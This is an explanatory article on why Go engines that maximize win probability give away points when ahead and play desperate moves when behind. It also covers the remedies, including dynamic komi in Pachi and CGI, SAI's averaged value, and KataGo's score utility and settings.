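# Why Go engines that maximize win probability give away points when ahead

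## What the engines do with a lead, and why

Programs that play the board game Go, called engines, often give away points once they are ahead. An engine with a comfortable lead will let its opponent take boundary points that any club player would claim, or will add a stone to its own territory that already looked safe. A ten-point lead may shrink to the smallest margin the rules allow, but the engine usually still wins. An engine that has fallen well behind may start to play moves that a beginner could refute.

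Both habits arise because these programs maximize win probability, the engine's estimate of its chance of winning by any margin. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose its moves this way, as did most strong engines of the ten years before it. They did not consider the score margin, the difference in points between the two players at the end of the game.

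### The game and the search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. At the end each player counts the points that their stones occupy or enclose, and the higher total wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called komi, often 7.5, with the half point preventing ties. In a handicap game the weaker player takes Black and starts with up to nine extra stones, while komi drops to half a point. Baudiš (2011) valued each extra stone at about 14 points in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, a thesis about his program Pachi. A program therefore begins far ahead when it receives several stones from a professional and far behind when it gives several to an amateur.

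Most strong engines since 2006 have used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible moves and rates each move by averaging many continuations. Each pass of the search, called a playout, starts at the current position and follows the tree down, at each step taking the move that scores best on a formula. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) gives one such formula, W/N + c√(log t / N), where N counts the playouts that have tried the move, W counts the wins among them, t counts the playouts for all moves in that position, and c sets how strongly the search favors moves it has hardly tried. When the playout leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, estimates who will win from there, and adds the result to the record of every move on the path. Older engines made this estimate by playing a semi-random game to the end. AlphaGo also had a value network,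 a neural network that estimates the outcome directly from the position. DeepMind trained it to predict the winner of games that AlphaGo's move-choosing network played against itself (Silver, 2016).

That result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win by half a point and a win by eighty both count as 1.

### Three ways to lose points

In the simplest case, every sensible move wins. Suppose an engine leads by 4.5 points and only two boundary plays remain, each worth one point. It wins whether it takes both or neither, so the choice doesn't affect its win probability. A move that gives up points without changing who wins is called a slack move.

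How an engine chooses among moves of equal value depends on the program. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule for Leela Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero. To each move's average value, Leela Zero adds a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the probability its network gave the move before any search and N is the number of visits the move has received so far. If the values are equal, the bonus alone determines which moves the search visits, and the visits spread out roughly in proportion to P. Leela Zero plays the move with the most visits, so its choice depends on the network's first guess, which the network learned to make from games in which extra points earned nothing.

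An engine may also trade points for safety. Take an engine that leads by 12 points but has a 2% chance of losing a large group of stones, which would cost it 40 points and the game. A reinforcing move removes the danger and lets the opponent gain four points elsewhere. Leaving everything else aside, reinforcement lifts the win probability from 98% to 100% and lowers the expected margin from 11.2 points to 8. An engine that maximizes win probability reinforces, and one that maximizes expected score does not. (The numbers are invented.)

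According to David Wu, who later wrote the engine KataGo, a strong engine that is ahead fortifies the territory it needs until even a mediocre amateur in a hurry could defend it, and gives up the surplus. Wu made the point in 2016, posting as lightvector, after Uberdude (2016) opened a discussion on a players' forum titled *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. This play looks strange, but Wu judged it "actually not a terrible way to secure victory".

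The remaining cause is noise, the only one that can produce real blunders. When one side is so far ahead that its win probability is close to 1, a safe, useful move rates only slightly above a useless one because, as Baudiš explained, the random games end in wins after either move.

A made-up curve shows how much this matters. It sets the win probability at 1/(1+exp(−lead/5)), with the lead in points. The S-shape is realistic, since Morandin and colleagues modeled win probability with curves of this family, but the 5 is only for illustration. The example compares two safe moves, one of which gains two points more than the other, using 10,000 independent playouts for each.

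| Lead in points | Win probability | With two more points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00% | 59.87% | 14.1 |
| 10 | 88.08% | 91.68% | 8.5 |
| 20 | 98.20% | 98.79% | 3.4 |
| 30 | 99.75% | 99.83% | 1.3 |

In the even game, the search is certain to pick the better move. At a lead of 30 points, the two moves lose about 25 and 17 of their 10,000 playouts, and the worse one scores higher by chance about one time in ten. If p is the win probability, a small gain of d points adds about d·p(1−p)/5 to it, while the standard error of the comparison, with n playouts for each move, is about √(2p(1−p)/n). As p approaches 1, the gain shrinks faster than the standard error, so the ratio of gain to error falls in proportion to √(p(1−p)). The program would need about 120 times as many playouts to distinguish the moves at a 30-point lead as reliably as in the even game.

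This kind of noise causes fewer mistakes as the lead shrinks. An engine that faces forty such choices at a lead of about 30 might pick wrongly four times and lose eight points. But by the time the lead has shrunk to 20, the better move stands out by more than three standard errors, and the engine almost stops losing points this way. By this arithmetic, noise reduces the lead without putting the win at risk.

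The arithmetic assumes that the playouts are unbiased, but real ones are biased. If every playout misreads the same fight, averaging more of them does not help. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, another thread on the same forum, lightvector argued that at millions of playouts this bias far outweighs sampling error. He compared the number an older engine computes to the chance of winning if two tipsy amateurs finished the game at high speed. Baudiš had such misjudgments in mind when he warned that an MCTS program with a big lead will carelessly enter sequences in which a mistake is likely, where a strong human would defend the last weak spots and keep things simple. A single such mistake can lose thirty points, and with them the whole lead, at once.

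Robert Jasiek argued in the thread that an engine that sometimes misreads positions should play the endgame perfectly whenever it can, so that it has points to spare when it makes a mistake. According to lightvector, slack play loses a game only if the engine has also misjudged some part of the board, since otherwise it would have kept the points it needed. Fixing the misjudgment saves the same games and makes the engine stronger everywhere else, which is why programmers had spent little effort on the silly-looking endgames. The two positions are compatible, because spare points protect against errors that the engine's own win probability leaves out, and this protection matters less as those errors become rarer.

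### The same objective from behind

When an engine trails by 30 points, the curve gives it a 0.25% chance of winning. Conceding two more points lowers that to 0.17%, a difference that is again barely detectable in 10,000 playouts. A loss by 32 points counts the same as a loss by 30, so the engine has no reason to keep the score close.

An engine that is far behind has a reason to look for playouts that still win, and in nearly all of these the opponent blunders. For example, the simulated opponent might overlook a crude threat to capture twenty stones one time in fifty. No professional would, but the search counts this as a 2% chance in a position that otherwise offers almost none. Baudiš wrote that the search would ideally come up with a sophisticated trap. Instead, it tends to find the move that the random simulations misjudge most, and such moves are trivial to refute. A strong human who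 gives a large handicap plays patiently and waits for small mistakes to add up.

The problem here is the model of the opponent. In Uberdude's thread, lightvector pointed out that human mistakes become rare very quickly as they become more obvious, but mistakes in playouts do not. He gave rough ranges from his own observation of games between well-matched players. With 40% to 50% of playouts won, engines usually did well enough at creating complications. At 30% to 45%, where the true chance with good play might be 5% to 20%, they often threw that chance away. Below 30%, the game was usually lost whatever they played. Another member, Mike Novack, objected that nobody should blame a program for trying a move with a 0.01% chance of success when the only alternative is to resign. That holds for hopeless positions, as lightvector agreed, but it does not excuse the play in the middle range, where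 the engine could still win.

### Why programs stopped maximizing the score

Programmers originally rewarded engines for points, which seems like the obvious way to stop them from giving points away. Chen (2004) observed that Go programs almost always tried to maximize expected territory. He wrote that this would make sense in a match played for a dollar a point, but that only winning counts in a tournament, so programs should maximize their chance of winning.

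The first version of Crazy Stone, one of the programs that made MCTS successful, still averaged points. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the 2006 paper that introduced the program, Coulom wrote, "In Crazy Stone, the value of a simulation is the score of the game." By November 2007, according to his slides, Crazy Stone picked the move with the best winning rate. He did not explain the change there, but he titled a slide on the resulting playing style "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot".

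In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly remarked that MoGo, a rival program of the same years, recorded 0 or 1 instead of the territory score because the former is "much more robust". They reported no experiment testing this.

A program that maximizes expected score can prefer a move that usually loses. Suppose one move wins by half a point 99 times in 100 and loses by half a point the other time, for an average of +0.49. Another captures a huge group and wins by 60 one time in ten, and otherwise loses by 5, for an average of +1.5. The program would choose the second move, even though it loses nine games in ten. Morandin and colleagues made the same objection to using the score as the reward in an engine like AlphaGo, because a small chance of an enormous win can outweigh a near-certain half-point win in the averages that the search computes.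 By lightvector's account in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, win or loss had in practice worked far better than pretty much any notion of expected score that anyone had tried, so the programs that played slack moves were also stronger.

### What people saw in the games

In July 2016, Uberdude started a thread about Zen, a commercial program that had just beaten a professional with a two-stone handicap. A 5-dan amateur, macelee, was less impressed. He reported that Zen, again with two stones, had led the professional Li Yuanqun for most of a game and then lost it through one silly endgame move. In about thirty games of his own, he found that the programs gave up points quite easily when leading, and that Crazy Stone, once a few points behind, went into a "crazy mode" of insane moves and lost by more than a hundred. Others in the thread doubted that this showed weak endgame play,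 and lightvector said he had only rarely seen a strong program lose a game that it was winning when the endgame began. That is hard to reconcile with macelee's account unless the programs mostly gave away points they did not need.

The clearest case in which losing points did matter is a later game at the World Go Championship. Zen led the Korean professional Park Junghwan by about the value of komi, in another professional's estimate. According to Uberdude in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Zen lost some of its lead, probably through slack moves, and then lost more near the end, when it mistook dead stones for living ones and had trouble with the komi and the scoring rules. This fits lightvector's earlier point that such a collapse takes both slack play and misjudgment.

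AlphaGo fell badly behind in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016, after it answered Lee's surprising 78th move wrongly. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quoted figures that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had posted during the game. The value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87, so for those eight moves AlphaGo was working from a wrong estimate, not playing slackly or desperately. Its strange moves came later. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, posted the same day, apetresc (2016) wrote that once White's surrounded stones had broken out, AlphaGo "basically melted down" and threw away its aji, the latent possibilities that a position still holds. Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University quoted by 9to5Google, attributed this to AlphaGo's objective.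 He said that a losing program that maximizes its win probability plays moves that work unless the opponent finds exactly the right answer. This fits the loss of aji, since every failed threat uses some up. But a search that was simply misreading the position could have produced similar moves, and the game record isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

All five games of that match ended in resignation, so nobody counted a final score. AlphaGo's game against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, on 23 May 2017 was counted, and AlphaGo won by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reported DeepMind's explanation. Hassabis told the press that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, not the size of the margin, and so takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". He was describing a trade of points for safety,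 and did not mention that indifference to the margin would have produced the same result.

The result also affected how professionals interpreted a figure that DeepMind released the next day. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said that the new AlphaGo was three handicap stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, but warned that such stones might not convert into human handicaps. Okun, who covered the event for the American Go Association, reported that professionals guessed this was because an AlphaGo that receives three stones may play slowly with its lead and give the opponent ample chances to catch up. If so, the figure overstates the gap between the two versions, but nobody at the event had tested the idea.

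The engines' indifference to the size of a lead is clearest in the games AlphaGo played against itself. The American professional Michael Redmond reviewed many of them in a video series. According to one viewer's summary, Redmond often found that the winning side led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with about twenty moves left, but won by only 0.5. He could not see how giving up those points made the win safer, but it never changed who won.

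Commentary of this kind is good evidence of how many points a move lost, but weaker evidence of why the engine played it. Twenty moves from the end, a professional can count every boundary on the board and say with some confidence that a move lost a point and removed no danger. This is much harder at move 150, when a stone added to a group that looks alive may be wasted, or may prevent an attack that the search found and the commentator missed. Telling which requires the engine's win probabilities for both the move it played and the one it passed over, and spectators of AlphaGo's games rarely had these. Even a small endgame choice like move 264 of the fifth game against Lee is open to argument. Bill Spight, an endgame specialist on the forum, calculated that AlphaGo had chosen a play worth 1 point over one worth 1.25, but added that the choice may not have lost even a single point in the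 final score.

An engine may also give up points to avoid a danger that exists only in its own estimates. Spight had the impression that programs underrate the leader's chances late in the game, and he proposed checking their win probabilities against the results of professional games. An engine with that bias would play unnecessarily safe moves, which would look slack to a spectator who had judged the position correctly.

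*SAI*, a 2020 follow-up by Morandin, Amato and colleagues to their first paper, attributes AlphaGo's poor endgame moves to the win-or-lose reward and cites two moves from a published collection of its games as examples. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so to measure the habit the researchers had two strong amateurs compare games by Leela Zero and by the researchers' own engine without knowing which was which.

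## Dynamic komi and other ways of shifting the target score

An engine with a 30-point lead can barely distinguish a good move from a useless one. It has no such trouble in an even game, so one remedy is to make the lopsided game look even. The program adds a fictitious komi inside its search. If it adds 30 points, a playout counts as a win only if the leader wins by more than 30. On the made-up curve used earlier, two moves that won 99.75% and 99.83% of their playouts would then win 50% and 60%. A program that is far behind credits itself with points instead. The real komi stays the same. Programmers call this dynamic komi because the added komi changes during the game.

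### Why programmers distrusted it

According to Baudiš, Go players who did not write programs had long been suggesting dynamic komi. Programmers were skeptical because it puts false results into the search tree, and nobody knew how to correct for them rigorously. For example, suppose the leader can choose between a move that wins by 5 points for certain and a gamble that wins by 35 half the time and otherwise loses. With 30 points of extra komi, the safe move never counts as a win and the gamble wins half its playouts, so the program chooses the gamble over a certain win.

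In *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a message to the computer-go mailing list, Stefan proposed a safeguard. The program would first search with the real komi. If the best moves were too close to separate, it would search again with a higher komi, but only among those moves, and repeat this until one stood out. The first search would eliminate the gamble in the example. The drawback is that choosing one move may take several searches.

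Some people changed the komi by hand. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs (2009–2011)*, a web page about using programs to study a Go problem, recommends adjusting the komi until the program rates the position as balanced. In a short reply to Baudiš, Althöfer (2012) discussed manually operated dynamic komi, the history of the name, and a new prize for handicap play.

### Three rules in Pachi

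Baudiš tried three ways of setting the extra komi in his program Pachi. By then, Many Faces of Go already used a method similar to the first, and Hiroshi Yamashita had independently added one similar to the second to his program Aya.

The linear rule applies only to handicap games. It sets the extra komi to 7 × H × (1 − m/200), where H is the number of handicap stones and m is the move number, and to zero after move 200. With six stones, Pachi as Black starts with 42 points of extra komi against it, which falls to 21 by move 100. Since Baudiš valued a stone at about 14 points, the rule offsets only half of the handicap. Values from 4 to 14 points per stone worked about equally well.

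The score-based rule shifts the komi to bring the average margin in recent playouts back to zero. It makes almost the full correction for most of the game, then very little once the board is about three-quarters full.

The value-based rule uses the win probability instead. Pachi raises the extra komi by one point when the probability is above 50% and lowers it by one point when the probability is below 45%. When it lowers a positive komi, it also records the value that proved too high. Baudiš called this record a ratchet, because Pachi never again raises the extra komi to that value. The invented run below starts with Pachi ahead and an extra komi of 8.

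| Step | Extra komi | Win probability | What Pachi does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 62% | Raises the komi to 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 57% | Raises the komi to 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 52% | Raises the komi to 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 41% | Sets the ratchet at 11, lowers the komi to 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 52% | Stays at 10, because the ratchet rules out 11 |

(The table follows Baudiš's description. His printed pseudocode would let the komi return to 11 at the last step.)

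Without the ratchet, the komi would flip between 10 and 11 while the position stayed the same. The flipping is worst near the end of the game, when the margin is almost settled and a single point of komi can turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. If Pachi's position gets worse, the komi and the ratchet come down together. Once the komi reaches zero, the ratchet is at 1, and from then on Pachi can give extra points to itself but no longer to its opponent. Baudiš found it curious that this one-way rule worked best.

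Pachi uses the linear rule for the first 20 moves, because the other two are unstable that early. It never credits itself with more than 30 points, and it credits itself with none once the board is 95% full, so that it can recognize a lost game and resign.

Pachi also changes the komi several times during the search for a single move, while keeping the same search tree. The averages in the tree therefore mix playouts that used different komi values, which is the kind of inaccuracy the skeptics had worried about. Baudiš still found that this method worked much better than adjusting the komi once per move.

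### What it did for Pachi's results

Baudiš tested the rules on a 19 by 19 board by having Pachi play against itself and GNU Go, an older open-source program that doesn't use MCTS. These are his results for even games.

| Pachi's rule | Opponent | Time per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GNU Go | 3.6 min | 27.3% ± 3.2% |
| Score-based | GNU Go | 3.6 min | 26.3% ± 2% |
| Value-based | GNU Go | 3.6 min | 29% ± 2.6% |
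| Score-based | Pachi, no rule | 3.6 min | 46% ± 2% |
| Score-based | Pachi, value-based | 3.6 min | 43.4% ± 1.8% |
| Value-based | Pachi, no rule | 3.6 min | 54.2% ± 3.4% |
| Value-based | Pachi, no rule | 10 min | 55.6% ± 2.2% |
| Value-based | Pachi, no rule | 20 min | 59.4% ± 3.2% |
| Value-based | Pachi, no rule | 30 min | 58.3% ± 3.4% |

The value-based rule improved Pachi's results against other copies of Pachi. Baudiš thought the benefit grew with thinking time, but it was only 5.2 percentage points larger at 20 minutes than at 3.6, slightly more than the combined error of about 4.7. The gain against GNU Go was not significant, although he believed, based on many other tests, that there was a small one. Pachi played worse with the score-based rule than with no rule.

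Dynamic komi was developed mainly for handicap games, where its benefit was clearer. When Pachi took Black and received one to six stones from GNU Go, both the linear and the value-based rule raised its winning rate. When Pachi took White and gave stones to GNU Go at its weakest setting, only the value-based rule helped. Even with dynamic komi, Pachi made poorer use of handicap stones than GNU Go's weakest setting did against the same opponent. Baudiš was unsure how meaningful this comparison was, because the weak GNU Go was playing another version of itself.

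He concluded that a search tree tolerates changes to its evaluation during a search, though Baudiš (2011), a journal article on the same work, presents this as a conjecture. For Pachi, this is a reasonable answer to the early objection. But the score-based rule also shifted the evaluation during the search, and it lost games, so the tree does not tolerate every shift.

### A separate win probability for each komi

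The first value networks made dynamic komi harder to use. A program that plays every game out to the end can change the komi by counting the result differently, but AlphaGo's value network could estimate the win probability only at a komi of 7.5. This could matter even without a handicap. At the World Go Championship, where the komi was 6.5, Zen lost a game to Mi Yuting in the narrow range of scores where a network built for 7.5 gets the winner wrong.

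In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave the network 41 outputs instead, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They generated 30 million self-play games and continued each one until the ownership of every point was clear. A single game could then train all 41 outputs. If Black finished 3 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a Black win at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above it. For one such position, the trained network gave Black a 60% chance of winning at a komi of 2.5, 42% at 5.5 and 34% at 7.5.

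Their dynamic komi rule finds the komi at which the win probability would fall between 45% and 55%, then sets the komi part of the way from the real value to that one. The fraction starts near 1 and falls to one half by about move 160. Since the network supplies the whole curve of win probability against komi, the program can set the komi directly instead of adjusting it one point at a time.

They tested the rule in their program CGI, which played 250 games at each handicap against an older version of itself, at one second per move. CGI played White in the handicap games, so it always gave the stones.

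| Handicap | No dynamic komi | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Even game | 80.8% ± 4.9% | 83.2% ± 4.6% |
| 1 stone | 74.0% ± 5.5% | 80.0% ± 5.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% ± 6.2% | 57.2% ± 6.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% ± 5.7% | 41.6% ± 6.1% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% ± 3.9% | 18.4% ± 4.8% |

The gain in even games is well within the margin of error. The gains at three and four stones are too large to be easily explained by chance, while the smaller evidence of a gain at one and two stones could be noise. A score-based rule that used playouts did about as well, with 22.0% at four stones. Baudiš's value-based rule, which had been the best in Pachi, did not help CGI. Wu and colleagues suggested that the network's win probability changes so sharply with the komi that adjusting it one point at a time is too slow.

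In another test, of 500 even games with a komi of 7.5, a program using the new network (which also predicted who would own each point) beat one using an ordinary value network 67.6% of the time. This is the largest gain in the paper, but came from the network's training and not from dynamic komi. Learning about margins apparently improved the network's ordinary estimates of win probability.

### Whether slack moves become rarer

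These results all measure playing strength by win rate, which cannot show whether a program has stopped playing slack moves, because slack moves by definition don't change who wins. A program could win more handicap games and still give away points in every game it was winning anyway.

Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, tested the slack moves directly. They prepared two versions of each of 14 endgame problems, with the same best move in both. In one version, only that move won the game. In the other, they changed the rest of the board so that Black was far ahead and would win with other moves too. Each program tried each version 100 times.

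Without dynamic komi, Pachi always found the best move when the game depended on it. Its average over the 14 problems fell to 48% when the move did not affect who won, and on six of them it never found the move. Since Pachi could evidently read these positions, most of its failures must come from the size of the lead. Dynamic komi raised the average to 62%, but lowered the score from 100% to 98% on the problems that decided the game. Pachi still scored zero on three of the problems with a large lead.

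Their own method makes the game exactly even without estimating any komi. It comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that break up into independent parts. The program adds a second board that has the same position with the colors swapped, and each playout covers both boards and produces one combined score. White's lead on one board always equals Black's lead on the other, so the total is balanced. The second player could tie by copying every move on the opposite board, but the method forbids copying the first move. The first player therefore comes out ahead if that move was better than the alternatives.

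Nakamura and Ishida added this to a simple open-source engine, libEGO. On the problems with a large lead, its average success rate rose from 43% to 71%, and it exceeded 80% on two problems that Pachi had never solved, with or without dynamic komi. But on the problems that decided the game, the average fell from 99% to 66%. They suggested that one reason was that the search gets little information for choosing between two local moves when neither is better in every context. The method also took about 7.5 times as long for the same number of playouts. It reduces slack play, but in this form it would lose games that the ordinary engine wins.

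### SAI

Morandin and colleagues began their own engine, SAI, in 2018 as a modified version of Leela Zero. Their network does not need a separate output for every komi. It describes the whole curve with two numbers, α and β, and gives the win probability as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where x is the number of bonus points for the player to move, including the real komi. The number α is the expected lead on the board, and β measures how settled that lead is. When β is high, a point or two of komi takes the win probability from near 0 to near 1.

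A finished game gives only one result at one komi, which is not enough to determine two numbers. SAI's training therefore branches new games from some positions in finished games, with the komi reset so that each starting position is even. Morandin and colleagues reported that the network did not learn both numbers correctly without this step.

To make the curve affect which move SAI plays, the researchers changed the value that the search maximizes. When SAI is ahead, the search can use the average win probability over a range of komi, from the real one up to the one that would make the current position even. Suppose SAI leads by 10 points and β is 0.4. One more point raises its real win probability from 98.2% to 98.8%, but raises the average from 83.1% to 87.5%, which is much easier for a search to detect. The program sets the range at the current position and keeps it for the whole search.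 Otherwise, as Morandin and colleagues pointed out, a line in which SAI blundered away its lead would earn it bonus points that partly hid the blunder.

The first tests, on a 7 by 7 board, used five positions with at least two winning moves. In three of them, SAI chose the higher-scoring move more often with the averaging turned on. In the other two, it already chose that move more than 90% of the time when it maximized only win probability. In one of those two, every legal move would have won, even a pass. So an engine that is indifferent to the margin doesn't always play slack moves, perhaps because its network suggests the higher-scoring move first.

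The researchers measured the downside of the averaging on the 9 by 9 board. The table gives mean results for three strong SAI networks, which used the averaging only when their win probability was above 50%. They played against themselves and against a weaker SAI network whose level was between a strong amateur's and a professional's. The margins are for the games the three networks won.

| Opponent and SAI's color | Won, ordinary value | Won, averaged value | Margin, ordinary | Margin, averaged |
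|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, White | 69.2% | 60.8% | 8.9 | 18.7 |
| Itself, Black | 30.0% | 29.3% | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Weaker network, White | 97.2% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 24.2 |
| Weaker network, Black | 97.2% | 96.2% | 17.4 | 34.8 |

Against the weaker network, SAI more than tripled its margin as White and lost fewer than two extra games in a hundred. Against an equal opponent, it also gained points as White but lost about one more game in twelve. The most extreme setting evaluated every position as even, which removed the incentive to take risks when SAI was losing. In a longer version of the paper, Morandin and colleagues report that this setting cut SAI's wins as Black against itself from 30% to 0.5%.

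SAI sometimes did better when it credited itself with points while giving a very large handicap. When the weaker network received two stones, partly offset by komi, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of their games without this credit. A moderate setting raised their win rates to 12.0% and 22.5%. The third strong network did not improve, and results at smaller handicaps were inconsistent.

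The blind comparison with Leela Zero was about slack moves. Each program played 200 games as White against the weaker network on the 9 by 9 board. Leela Zero won all 200, and SAI, using the averaged value, won 194. The researchers drew 20 wins at random from each program and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4-dan and 3-dan, then separately estimated each game's final score and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

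The two judges found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games and in 11 of Leela Zero's (p = 0.013). SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3 (p < 0.001). In the 32 games where both judges called their score estimates reliable, the averages were 15.0 for SAI and 6.0 for Leela Zero.

Twenty games each is a small sample, and the p-value of 0.013 comes from a chi-square test, which somewhat overstates significance with counts this low. Fisher's exact test gives about 0.03. The judges were also much weaker players than the programs, so they probably caught the obvious losses of points and missed subtler ones. Since the opponent was weak, both programs must have spent much of each game far ahead, where slack moves don't endanger the win and are most common. The experiment does not show how often either program would play such moves in a close game or on the full board.

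It also compares two different networks, so the judges' verdicts alone cannot show that the averaged value made the difference. The margins suggest that it did, because with the ordinary value the strong SAI networks beat the same opponent as White by 7.5 points on average, close to Leela Zero's 6.3.

SAI's play was tidier, but Leela Zero beat the same SAI network, with the same setting, in 359 of 400 games. When SAI played the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo in May 2019, the researchers turned the averaging off because their priority was to win. SAI won all three games, and the researchers reported that it began to play suboptimal moves once it was ahead.

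## KataGo's score utility and handicap settings

Dynamic komi changes what counts as a win. Some programmers instead kept the usual definition of a win and gave the engine a small bonus for a larger margin. According to Baudiš, both Pachi and Fuego, another open-source engine, reserved 4% of a playout's value for the score margin, up to a cap of 40 points. On that scale, a half-point win is worth about 0.96, each additional point adds 0.001, and a win by 40 points or more is worth 1.

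The bonus helps most when the moves have nearly the same win probability. On the made-up curve used earlier, two more points at a lead of 30 add only 0.08 percentage points of win probability, while the bonus adds as much as 0.2. The bonus is also too small to do much harm, since even the full 40 points cannot make up for losing more than about four percentage points of win probability.

KataGo, David Wu's open-source engine, gives far more weight to points. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learns by playing against itself. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) wrote that he made the score count to improve KataGo's handicap play and make it more useful to people reviewing their games. A reviewer learns little from an engine that gives every move in a won position a 99% chance of winning.

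### The formula

KataGo's search maximizes a quantity called utility. For a game that ends with a margin of x points, the utility is

±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so one percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. The second term is the score utility, where b is the board width, 19 on a full-sized board, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 for the remaining 17. The score utility is steepest at x₀, and KataGo resets x₀ before each search to the margin its network predicts for the current position.

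The arctangent flattens out on both sides, so the score utility stays between −c and c. This prevents the mistake that engines made when they maximized expected score. In the earlier example, such an engine gambled on a 60-point win and usually lost by 5. With x₀ at zero, KataGo's curve gives a 60-point win only about five times the weight of a 5-point loss, rather than twelve times. The score utility therefore favors the near-certain half-point win even on its own, and the win-or-loss term favors it overwhelmingly.

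If the curve stayed centered on zero, an engine with a big lead would be on the flat part and would again gain little utility from extra points. One example is a lead of 20 points on a full-sized board, with c = 0.4 and no uncertainty about the score. If x₀ is also 20, two more points add 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(2/19), or about 0.027, which is worth about 1.3 percentage points of win probability. If x₀ were zero, they would add only about 0.012. The table gives the value of two more points at other leads, in percentage points of win probability.

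| Lead in points | x₀ follows the lead | x₀ stays at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

With re-centering, two points are worth the same at any lead. Per point, this is about six times what Pachi and Fuego paid.

### Trading safety for points

An engine with this utility will accept a slightly lower chance of winning for more points. In the earlier example, an engine with a 12-point lead could give up four points to remove a 2% danger to a large group. KataGo's formula, with c = 0.4 and x₀ at the expected margin of 11.2, gives a utility of 0.958 for reinforcing and 0.965 for playing elsewhere, so KataGo would play elsewhere. It would reinforce if the danger rose above about 2.3%.

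The same term discourages desperate moves when KataGo is behind. Suppose KataGo trails by 30 points and considers a crude threat that its search gives a one-in-fifty chance of gaining 40 points and winning the game. With c = 0.4, KataGo plays the threat if failure would lose three points, but not if it would lose four.

These figures assume that the final margin is certain. In practice, KataGo's network predicts an average margin and a standard deviation, and KataGo averages the score utility over a bell curve with those values. The wider the bell curve, the more of it lies on the flat parts of the arctangent. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the two extra points in the example are worth about 1.1 percentage points of win probability instead of 1.3. They are worth about 0.9 with a standard deviation of 20, and 0.6 with 40. The incentive to gain extra points is therefore weakest while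 large fights are undecided and strongest late in the game, when the boundaries are nearly settled and a wasted point is easiest to see.

Even with the score utility, KataGo takes risks when it is behind. According to the release notes for version 1.3, one free extra stone is worth about 14 points, but older networks might report a 20-point advantage. That figure was the predicted average score if KataGo played both sides to the end, and it correctly included about six more points that the losing side would give up by taking risks to turn the game around. Since version 1.3, KataGo has by default shown users the lead instead, which is the number of points that would make the game even.

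The utility still uses the self-play average. Wu told dfan and others in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that he was nervous about using the lead instead, because this might undermine the mathematical basis for adding the two terms together.

An average score can also be a poor guide to who will win. In Gomoto's (2019) thread *Score mean versus probability*, another member warned that a positive score can go with a low win probability. A player who wins by 30 points 40% of the time and loses by 5 the rest of the time is ahead by 9 points on average but more likely to lose.

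### Practice with lopsided games

A network trained only on even games would predict the score unreliably in lopsided positions, so Wu varied the games that KataGo plays against itself. The komi usually stays close to 7, but in 5% of games KataGo draws it from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. So about one game in sixty starts with a komi more than ten points from normal.

Another 5% are handicap games, in which Black gets up to three free moves on a full-sized board. In nine out of ten of these, KataGo raises the komi to compensate White, so at most about one game in 200 begins with an uncompensated handicap. In 2.5% of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move, sometimes a completely random one, which gives the network practice in answering mistakes.

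AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, resigned lost games during training. KataGo plays every game to the end, so each one provides a final score to learn from. To save time, it searches less once the losing side's win probability has stayed below 5% for five turns, and it records fewer of these positions, down to a tenth of the usual share as the probability approaches zero. Wu kept some of them because KataGo still tries to improve its score after the winner is clear. He thought the varied games had little effect on overall strength and included them mainly to make KataGo a better tool for analyzing amateur games.

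This training probably also affects slack moves through the probabilities the network assigns to moves before the search begins, which often determine which of several roughly equal moves the engine plays. KataGo's network learned from searches that rewarded extra points, unlike Leela Zero's, so it should tend to give the higher-scoring move a higher initial probability.

### The settings

KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lets users change how much the score matters. These are the defaults as of May 2024.

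| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| staticScoreUtilityFactor | 0.10 | Weight of a score curve that stays centered on zero |
| dynamicScoreUtilityFactor | 0.30 | Weight of the curve that KataGo re-centers before each search |
| dynamicScoreCenterZeroWeight | 0.20 | Moves the center of the second curve 20% of the way back toward zero |
| dynamicScoreCenterScale | 0.75 | Narrows the second curve to three quarters of the board width |
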